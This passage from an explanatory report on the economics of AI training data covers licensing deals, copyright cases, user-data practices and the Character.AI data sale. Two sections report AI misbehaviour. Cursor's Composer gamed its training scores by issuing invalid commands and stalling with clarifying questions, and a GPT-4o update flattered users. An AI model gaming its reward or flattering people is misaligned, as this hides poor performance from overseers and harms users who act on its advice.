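Competitors may avoid paying for data by using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A reader of Zhu and Kang's article objected that data loses value over time if other companies can copy its effects. Yet those competitors also seem to want original data, which suggests that copying answers doesn't give them everything they need. Kourabi and Patel think Surge AI sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for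 AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to attract customers, including Chinese developers.

Models now also help build the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed changes to public code into 21,336 usable tasks. A model worked out how to install each program, and software checked that the tests failed before each change and passed after it. Another process, SWE-smith, has a model insert new bugs into working code. Both processes reuse programs and tests that people wrote for other reasons, so AI developers need to commission much less work.

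Outside programming, automation has been less successful. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many companies have a model quickly write a copy of a website, but that the copy is often too faulty to use. In January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, who expected models to write more of them as the models became more reliable. If that happens, developers will need fewer hours of expert work for each environment, though they may build many more environments.

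Mercor is preparing for such changes. In July it bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating business software for agents to practise in. Mercor also forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI startups and large companies that want to test or adapt models themselves. It was raising money when it made this forecast. Even if Mercor sells less to model developers, the developers might not spend less on human data, because they could hire the same experts directly.

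The best argument that demand will last is that this market still barely covers most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looked at 29 tests of AI agents and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. It estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. For example, the tests cover much of what lawyers do but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries or court clerks.

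Mercor sells the tests and training data that would fill these gaps. It acknowledges that a list of 29 tests must understate coverage. The list also leaves out tests that models have already mastered, and developers may have privately trained models on work that no public test covers. Mercor also found that coverage is better in occupations with larger total wages. Developers seem to have started where automation would pay most, so they may offer less for tests and data on each of the hundreds of occupations that remain.

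## What sets the price of a licence for existing work?

People won't write tasks for an AI developer unless the pay covers their time, so commissioned work has a minimum price. Existing works have no such minimum, because their creators have already made them, another copy costs almost nothing, and developers have often taken them without asking. Licences have sold for from two cents for an image to $5,000 for a book. These prices depend at least as much on lawsuits and bargaining power as on how much the works improve a model.

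### What buyers got, and who received the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected the reported terms of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, including these:

| Seller and buyer | What the buyer got | Reported price | Did creators get a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Newspaper articles and archives | Over $250 million for five years | No |
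| Reddit, Google | A continuous feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year | No |
| New York Times, Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Wiley, several AI companies | Scientific publications | $23 million | No |
| Taylor & Francis, Microsoft | Academic journals and textbooks | About $10 million | Unclear |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Yes, half |
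| Freepik, unnamed AI companies | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents an image | No |
| SourceAudio, ElevenLabs and Music.AI | Songs cleared for AI training | $10 million over several years | Yes |
| Independent labels, European music-AI companies | Individual tracks | €0.30–€2 a track | Yes |
| Video makers, OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–$4 a minute | Yes |

Most of these licences let the seller license the same material to others. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive. But Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that News Corp has since agreed to let Meta use its content for up to $50 million a year, so any exclusivity in the OpenAI deal must have been partial or temporary.

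The totals also cover more than training. OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI products. Google uses Reddit's feed for search as well as training, and Amazon can use the newspaper's articles in summaries from its Alexa assistant. An outsider can't tell how much of each payment was for training.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only seven of the 24 deals as compensating the people who made the material. In most of the others, the money went to companies such as News Corp, Reddit and Wiley, and not to their journalists, users or researchers. The count is a little rough, because their own list marks eight deals as paying creators, and the 24 include free public datasets, two corporate investments, Mercor's business and the settlement of a lawsuit. Without those five entries, six of the remaining 19 deals pay creators, so the conclusion hardly changes.

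Ownership of the rights explains much of this pattern. Newspapers usually own what their staff write, and Reddit's terms of service let it license users' posts. But book publishers generally don't hold the right to license a book for AI training, because authors have kept it. HarperCollins therefore needed its authors' consent to sell licences, and they got half the money. Le Monde's journalists receive 25% of the newspaper's revenue from its AI deals, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to pressure from the journalists' union.

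### From training to answers

A developer can also use an article without training on it. In retrieval, software fetches the article when a user asks a question and gives the text to the model, which writes an answer from it. The model doesn't retain the article, so the developer needs access to it again the next time someone asks.

Rob Kelly, who used to run a magazine publisher's licensing business, discusses his list of 99 AI licensing deals in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and by his count training is now the emphasis in roughly 40–50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so these figures don't show that half of the buyers have stopped paying for training, and Kelly doesn't think training deals are finished.

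In newer deals, buyers pay for content used in answers. Amazon has agreed to pay Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, based on how much Amazon uses its content. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button for requesting a quote inside the answer, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a customer. Yelp may value that customer more than any fee for its reviews.

One reason for the shift is that a model can't have learned this morning's news in training. Another is that an article's contribution to an answer is much easier to measure when the model looks the article up than when it was trained on it. A company can remove the article, ask the question again and compare the two answers. To run the same test on training data, it has to train another model without the article.

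Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, describe a pilot in which Google pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini or in Google's AI search features. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the pilot has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. Participants see a monthly payment figure but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

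In principle, this scheme comes closer to paying for marginal value than a lump sum for an archive does. But Google decides which contributions count and how much they are worth. Publishers can't check either decision and can only accept the figure or leave. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked like a "legal fig leaf". Google calls it an early experiment in rewarding good content.

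Even perfect measurement might not produce large payments. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports media writer Brian Morrissey's argument that most content isn't unique enough to sell. A publisher may have the world's best enchilada recipe, but a model needs only one, and there are thousands of others.

Pachal replies that companies already pay for web content when AI systems need it to answer questions, though the money seldom goes to publishers. Firms such as Exa and Tavily collect material from the web and resell it, in a market worth about $1 billion by one estimate. Part of that money pays for finding and cleaning the pages, so the total doesn't measure what the pages themselves are worth. It does show that buyers will pay for content that is convenient to use.

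### What the courts have added to the price

A developer that copies works without permission may have to pay damages, so the chance of losing in court affects what it will pay for a licence. In the United States, the outcome usually depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

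The largest payment so far came from Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit three authors filed in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The first payments were expected by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

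The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, which is the price of ending a piracy claim, though people often quote it as the price of a book for AI training. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof that the owner lost money. For 482,000 books, the total could have been anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion. The sum Anthropic agreed to reflects that range and Anthropic's chances in court. It doesn't depend on how much any book improved Claude, and well-known and obscure books earn about the same amount.

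Anthropic's payment did not give it a licence to the books, and it has to delete the pirated files. Licences for the same books would have cost $2.4 billion at the $5,000 a title that Microsoft paid HarperCollins.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took a different view of the law in Kadrey v. Meta, the case in which Meta's expert put one book's effect at under 0.06%. Chhabria considered three ways training might harm the market for the authors' books.

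A model might reproduce the books, but Meta's Llama could not do so to any useful extent, since neither side's expert got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them.

The authors' main argument was that they might lose licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. Anyone who copies a work without paying deprives its owner of a fee, so if courts counted that loss as harm, fair use could never protect anyone. He concluded that it didn't matter whether a market for licensing books existed or would develop.

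The model might also help people produce many competing books, which Chhabria called market dilution. He took this seriously because someone who buys a romance novel written by a model may not buy one written by a person. Alsup had dismissed such competition, comparing it to what happens when schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because a model lets one person produce countless books with very little effort. But the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their own books, so he ruled for Meta. The ruling covered only those authors, and he added that in many circumstances developers would need to pay for such use.

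Dilution makes the combined effect of many works legally important. Judges ask what would happen if copying like the defendant's were widespread, so a developer can't defend itself just by showing that one book made no difference. Chhabria compared a world where models are trained on copyrighted books with one where models are trained without them, which is close to ablating all those books at once.

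The authors with the best dilution claims may not be those whose books improve a model most. Chhabria expected little harm to the market for Agatha Christie's novels, but more to the markets for lesser-known authors' books and for typical romance or spy novels. Another typical romance novel probably adds almost nothing to a model trained on thousands of them, but its author might still have a strong claim.

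### The rulings of 2026

In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross was a start-up building a rival service. Its contractor used thousands of those summaries to write questions, then paired the questions with passages from judgments to produce about 25,000 memos. Ross trained its search engine on these memos.

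Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross's use of the summaries was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. The ruling upheld a district court decision that, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains, had counted harm to Thomson Reuters' ability to sell its data for training, the kind of harm Chhabria had refused to count.

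Unlike a chatbot, Ross's system only found passages in existing judgments and wrote nothing new. The court stressed this difference, but lawyers expect chatbot cases to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that chatbot developers should take the ruling as a warning. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use.

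The next major test is the group of cases against OpenAI that includes The New York Times' lawsuit. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls it the most important opportunity yet to resolve the dispute. The US Department of Justice has told the court that training is fair use, but conceded that an output that reconstructs an original work may not be. Documents made public in September could help the newspaper show harm to its market. According to Pachal, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT wrote that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period".

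According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), US courts had not settled by 5 November whether developers may train on copyrighted work. Developers and publishers therefore have to agree on prices without knowing whether the developer needs permission.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a developer has already trained a model on a newspaper's archive without permission. Using the archive in future models would be worth $1 million more to the developer than using substitutes. The developer also sees a 20% chance that the newspaper will sue and win $50 million, an expected cost of $10 million. It will therefore pay up to $11 million for a licence that also settles the newspaper's claims.

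The newspaper expects to lose $2 million by licensing, because some subscribers will get its reporting from the model and cancel. It has decided it can't afford a lawsuit, though the developer doesn't know this, so the newspaper will accept anything above $2 million. The price will lie between $2 million and $11 million, depending on how well each side bargains. The table shows what happens if one thing changes and the two sides agree on the midpoint.

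| What changes | Least the newspaper accepts | Most the developer pays | Halfway price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 million | $11 million | $6.5 million |
| The archive adds nothing beyond its substitutes | $2 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| The archive adds $5 million | $2 million | $15 million | $8.5 million |
| The chance of a judgment doubles to 40% | $2 million | $21 million | $11.5 million |
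| Courts rule that the copying was lawful | $2 million | $1 million | No deal |
| The developer has never copied the archive | $2 million | $1 million | No deal |
| Licensing would cost the newspaper $12 million | $12 million | $11 million | No deal |

An archive that adds no value to the model still sells for $6 million, and one that adds $1 million sells for $6.5 million. Doubling the legal risk raises the price of the second archive more than making it five times as useful does. An outsider couldn't work out that archive's training value from its $6.5 million price, because an archive worth $11 million to a developer with no legal risk would sell for the same price.

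If the developer has never copied the archive, it can avoid all the legal risk by leaving the archive out. It then has no reason to pay more than the $1 million the archive adds, which is less than the newspaper would lose. In this example, the two sides can make a deal only because the developer copied the archive first.

The newspaper does better if it can afford to sue. Suppose it also sees a 20% chance of winning $50 million, and a lawsuit would cost each side $3 million. Suing is worth $7 million to the newspaper, so it won't accept less than $9 million for a licence that also costs it $2 million in subscriptions. The developer would pay up to $14 million, because a deal saves its legal costs too. Being able to sue raises the lowest possible price for the same archive from $2 million to $9 million. Kelly sees a similar divide among real publishers. Large ones have lawyers, small ones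 mostly want readers to discover them, and those in the middle have neither advantage.

Legal uncertainty encourages a developer that has already copied an archive to pay to settle a lawsuit. But Pachal thinks it has slowed the growth of a general market for training data, since nobody wants to build a system for buying something that a court may soon rule is free to use.

### Do deals prove that content is valuable?

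A price is good evidence of value when the buyer could have refused the deal without losing anything by it. The purchases of unpublished video come close to meeting this condition. The footage had never been online, so the buyers could not have copied it already and had no lawsuit to settle. They paid $1 to $4 a minute and about $5 million in total, which works out to between 21,000 and 83,000 hours of video. They presumably expected the footage to be worth at least what they paid.

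News deals are weaker evidence, because developers had often used the articles before they negotiated. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, so any payment from OpenAI also settles the case. The $50 million a year that News Corp receives might be mostly for training, for showing articles in answers, or for avoiding a lawsuit.

Kelly points out that $50 million a year is small compared with a media company's revenue, but that nearly all of it is profit because the articles already exist. News Corp could therefore be right to accept far less than the articles cost to produce, so the price doesn't reliably measure either that cost or what OpenAI gained.

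HarperCollins' price is hard to interpret too. Microsoft paid $5,000 for each title when it could have bought a copy for perhaps $20. Most of the difference must have paid for permission and any convenience of getting the text from the publisher. If higher courts adopt Alsup's view that training on books is lawful, developers will be able to buy printed copies and scan them, and permission will lose much of its value even though the books will be just as useful for training.

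### Does a shortage of deals prove that content is worthless?

Meta's conduct suggests that something other than low value explains the lack of licensing deals, though its lawyers called the value of individual books insignificant. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, enough for 20,000 titles at HarperCollins' price, and its employees wrote that books were the best resource they could think of.

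Some publishers didn't reply to Meta, and only one proposed a price. Many didn't own the necessary rights, which belonged to thousands of separate authors, and no organisation could license them together. In spring 2023, after the matter had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on its pirated copies from LibGen. It then confirmed that LibGen held most of the works certain publishers could have licensed to it, and gave up on licensing.

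Meta still thought the books were as useful as before, but unlicensed copies gave it a cheap alternative to paying for a licence, at least as long as it thought it could use them legally.

The cost of making deals can also prevent them. Suppose 100,000 books would each add $300 to a model's value, or $30 million in all, and finding each author and agreeing a contract costs $500. The developer would spend $50 million on contracts before paying any author, so it would buy nothing. If one organisation could license all the books under a single contract, it and the developer would have nearly $30 million to bargain over.

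Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid licences. If judges count lost licence fees as harm, every licence a developer buys is evidence that a market exists, which strengthens the next author's case. According to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the law firm Sterne Kessler's account of the appeal hearing, some courts may recognise a market for training data that is still emerging. Under Chhabria's reasoning, buying a licence would not affect the next case.

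Sometimes the missing deals do reflect low marginal value, as when a publisher's articles repeat what fifty others report.

Owners may also refuse to sell because the content is valuable. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross then paid a contractor that used the summaries anyway. Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the summaries. Ross hoped law firms would switch from Westlaw to its service, and some did. Ross might have paid well for a licence, but probably not enough to make up for the customers Westlaw stood to lose.

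## What is the data of a product's own users worth?

A newspaper can ask a developer for money because it owns something the developer wants. People who use a chatbot or a coding tool also produce training material, but the developer already has it, and users usually gave permission when they accepted the terms of service. Users are seldom paid for this material, so there are few prices to study, and the best evidence of its value is what developers have managed to do with it.

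### How use becomes training material

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an email turning down a wedding invitation, then deletes a stiff sentence, adds a joke and sends it. The developer can use her request as a prompt, so that the next model is trained on something people really ask for. Her finished email can serve as an example to imitate, and pairing it with the draft gives a comparison in which hers is the better answer. If she pressed the thumbs-up button, the developer also has a score for the draft.

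Developers have to filter their users' data before training on it. They leave out data from people who have refused to let it be used for training, try to remove names and other personal details, and drop spam and near-duplicates. Much of what remains is hard to interpret, because few people rate answers, and someone who closes the window may have got what they wanted or given up.

### Training on the Tab key

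Programmers give a clearer signal, since they accept or reject a coding tool's suggestions as they work. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company began using programmers' decisions for RL in 2025.

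In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being right for the programmer, its expected score is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected score only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Training on these scores teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The real scores also depend on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

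The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the gain was in fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Cursor compared the new model only with the old one, so we can't tell whether another source of scores would have worked as well.

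Cursor also needs fresh data constantly, because its training method works properly only on suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, the company has to release the new version and collect users' responses for 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests arrive. One programmer's responses make no visible difference to a batch of that size, but the method can't work without responses from programmers as a group.

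Other developers can copy the technique. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads for eleven seconds before deciding is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Such errors could teach a model to avoid suggestions that take time to read.

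### Learning from an agent's users

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into scores, updates the model, and tests it for anything that has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the update.

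Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but they were measured while people did their own work, not on a benchmark.

Composer also learned to get good scores without helping. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell until Cursor changed the scoring.

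Real users made these faults easier to notice because they complain when a tool stops doing its job, but this only works if they can tell that something has gone wrong.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

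OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check, and that the users' ratings probably made the flattery worse.

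The following invented scores show how this can happen. Training combines a main score for quality with users' ratings:

| | Main score | Users' rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Training makes frank answers more likely when ratings have a 20% weight, but at 30% it makes flattering answers more likely, and every further update pushes the model toward flattery.

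OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was badly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

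A rating is most useful when the person giving it can find out whether the answer was good. A programmer whose code crashes will know within minutes that the answer was bad. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up and regret following it a year later, after the developer has used the rating.

### What companies take, and on what terms

Google trains on adults' Gemini chats from personal accounts by default, and human reviewers see some of those chats, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a summary of the company's help pages. Those pages don't distinguish between free and paying users. Until November 2026, people who didn't want Google to train on their chats had to stop saving their history. Google then announced separate settings for saving history and for training, McNeal reports in *Google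 now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (2026).

Anthropic used to leave most consumer chats out of training unless users sent feedback. In August 2025, it began asking people on its free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats, with the switch set to allow it by default. If they allow it, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The choice covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI still let users decide in their settings whether to allow training.

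Meta has more kinds of data to draw on. In May 2025 it extended its training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts to the European Union, where people can object to this use. It also trains on what people ask its assistant, but not on private messages between friends unless someone shares them with the assistant. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with the assistant to choose which posts and advertisements people see in most countries, so a conversation can earn the company money even if no model trains on it.

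Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or API unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to business customers either. A company with 10,000 employees can refuse for all of them, and may take a large contract elsewhere if the developer objects. Its documents may also contain its clients' secrets. As a result, developers' logs probably contain less of the confidential work that professionals do, which gives developers a reason to pay for working papers and simulated offices.

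A developer loses very little data by letting individuals refuse training if few do. If training is allowed unless the user changes a setting, the developer keeps most of the data, so it can offer everyone a choice even if it values the data highly as a whole.

### Twenty-one million accounts at auction

In late 2026 a large store of chats came up for sale. Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October, when it was losing $8–9 million a month. It had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists, and the records also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given some of them.

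TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) points out that long, candid conversations could help train chatbots to sound more human and keep people engaged. Such conversations are also hard to anonymize because people reveal so much about themselves.

The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the sale. They noted that Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that the same policy allowed it to transfer data along with its business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one.

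States had also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract contained none of them. According to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, the buyer would have had no duty to delete people's data when they asked.

*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argued that, before the sale, the court should establish whether the company had a right to collect the data and build models from it. According to Mondaq, Kentucky had already accused Character.AI of changing how it used people's data after collecting it, so that it could train its model. A buyer who might later have to delete the data, or a model trained on it, has reason to pay less.

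An investment firm's newly formed company won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said adults' information would move with the service so that they could keep using it, but minors' accounts and data would not. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

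Of the $32 million, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer would also get the website, apps, brand, AI models and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. Dividing the bid by about 19 million adult US accounts gives roughly $1.70 each, but this is a poor measure of what the chats are worth.

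The chats could be worth more than $32 million to the buyer if the rest of the business, which loses money every month, is a burden. They could also be nearly worthless for training and still matter, because users would leave if their characters forgot them.

The same bidder's opening offer of $10 million was also for the app and the data together, although *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described it as an offer for the data. The bid then more than tripled even though the final terms left out minors' data, so competition and the other terms clearly affected the price. Disney's separate $20 million bid was for a licence to some of the company's technology, without the app or the chats, so the difference between the two bids doesn't give the value of the chats. To find that value, the company would have needed bids for the same business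 with and without the chats.

### Why users are rarely paid

People might demand payment for their data because they lose some privacy by sharing it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show why they can seldom get enough to make up for the loss. When people resemble one another, each person's data also reveals something about the others. If a company can already predict someone from other people's data, that person gives up little more privacy by sharing their own, so they can't charge much for it.

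Suppose a platform wants to predict what Ann and Ben will do. They are so alike that if the platform knows everything about one, it can work out 90% of what it wants to know about the other. In the simplest version of the model, this share is the square of the correlation between them, so the correlation is about 0.95. Full knowledge of either person is worth $10 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at $5 and Ben values his at $20.

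| Who shares | Platform's gain before paying | Ann's loss of privacy | Ben's loss of privacy | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ann only | $19 | $5 | $18 | −$4 |
| Both | $20 | $5 | $20 | −$5 |

If Ann shares her data, Ben loses $18 worth of privacy whatever he does. Refusing to share his own would protect only the remaining $2 worth, so he will sell for anything above $2. Likewise, if Ben shares, Ann will sell for anything above 50 cents. The platform can therefore buy both their data for about $2.50. It ends up $17.50 better off, but Ann and Ben lose $25 worth of privacy between them, which leaves them $22.50 worse off after the payments.

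In general, the lowest price a person will accept is:

value of her privacy × (share the platform knows if she sells − share it would know anyway)

The bracket is another leave-one-out value. With a million similar people instead of two, it shrinks almost to zero, even if each of them cares a lot about privacy.

Ann and Ben could both turn down these offers if each expected the other to refuse. But the platform could then pay Ann $5 for her data alone. It would learn 90% of what it wanted to know about Ben without paying him, and he could not prevent this by himself.

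Sharing isn't always wasteful. If Ben valued his privacy at $6, both people's data would be worth more to the platform than to them, though the platform would still keep most of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also count a free or better service as payment, and many people use a chatbot for free. That fits Gemini's paying subscribers less well, since Google can also use their chats by default. In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

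Their model is about predicting individuals, whereas a language model mostly learns what people in general want. The same reasoning applies where one person's habits predict another's well. Once a coding model has learned from thousands of Python programmers, it can predict much of what another programmer will accept before it has any of her data. She therefore has little bargaining power, however much the programmers' data is worth together. Users of a discussion site are in a similar position when the site licenses their posts.

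### Does AI feedback make users less necessary?

Model judges can replace some of the scores that users provide. GitHub improved the model that suggests edits in Copilot by designing a grader and using it for RL on unlabeled code samples. Developers can also have a model simulate users, which costs less than waiting for real people and avoids risking damage to anyone's work.

But a simulated user's wishes are invented. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to reproduce the computer on which Composer works than the person directing it. A model judge may rate an edit as excellent when the programmer is about to delete it because of something she knows about the project but never typed. The product's developer has to observe whether she kept the edit.

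AI feedback therefore makes each additional routine rating less useful, but it makes a reliable sample of what people want more useful, because developers can use that sample to correct AI judges that produce millions of scores. A few thousand careful judgements are enough to evaluate a model, and even a fairly small product has that many users.

The GPT-4o update shows why the sample needs more than instant approval. An edit that stays in the code, or a customer who doesn't need to ask again, is better evidence than a thumbs-up. Developers can collect this evidence only if people keep using the product and let the company record what happens next.

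### Does having many users keep a company ahead?

Having more users helps most with rare requests. If one request in ten million concerns an obscure programming language, a service with 400 million requests a day receives 40 of them daily. A rival with 1% of the traffic would take 100 days to receive 40. Both services receive far more examples of common requests than they need.

Having many users may matter more as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. Each user will then give feedback less often, though it will be clearer because it concerns a finished piece of work. A company with few users might have to wait a long time to collect enough feedback.

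Old scores, however, lose much of their use for this kind of training as soon as the model changes. A company that stops attracting users can still reuse past users' requests as prompts, but it can't rely on last year's acceptances for long. Any advantage Cursor has comes mainly from its current users. Character.AI went bankrupt despite having millions of users and a vast archive of conversations.

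Cursor's later model Composer 2.5 rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding and cost $0.44 per task on one index, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But Cursor also chose a strong pretrained model, built simulated tasks and spent heavily on RL, so the result doesn't show how much its users' data contributed.

The published results show that user data can improve a product within hours, but they don't rule out that a rival with fewer users could catch up by other means. Cursor could test this by training copies of the same model on data from 1%, 10% and all of its users, with the same computing power for each. If the copy trained on 1% did almost as well as the copy trained on all users, a large user base would give Cursor little protection from rivals.

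## What happens to the supply of human work, and can creators bargain together?

An existing article stays just as useful even if AI developers pay nothing for it. The price matters more for future articles, because most writers need an income to keep writing.

Suppose a newspaper pays a reporter $80,000 a year to cover a county's courts, and her stories bring in $90,000 from readers and advertisers. AI products begin to answer questions from her stories, fewer people visit the newspaper's website, and the income falls to $60,000. The stories are worth $10,000 a year to each of five AI developers. If each developer paid $5,000, the newspaper would earn $85,000 and keep the reporter, and everyone would gain. But no developer would pay the missing $20,000 alone, and each would rather let the other four pay. If nobody pays, the coverage ends, and the developers lose reporting worth $50,000 a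 year to them, which is twice what they would have paid in fees.

Google searches sent 33% fewer visitors to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Search engines were adding AI-generated answers during that year, but the figures don't show how much of the fall those answers caused.

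### Many creators and one buyer

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, use a mathematical model to study how AI companies' payments affect what people create. It has many creators and a single AI company. Each user's question has a best answer, and each creator's work is an imperfect guide to it:

creator's work = best answer + her own error + β × shared error

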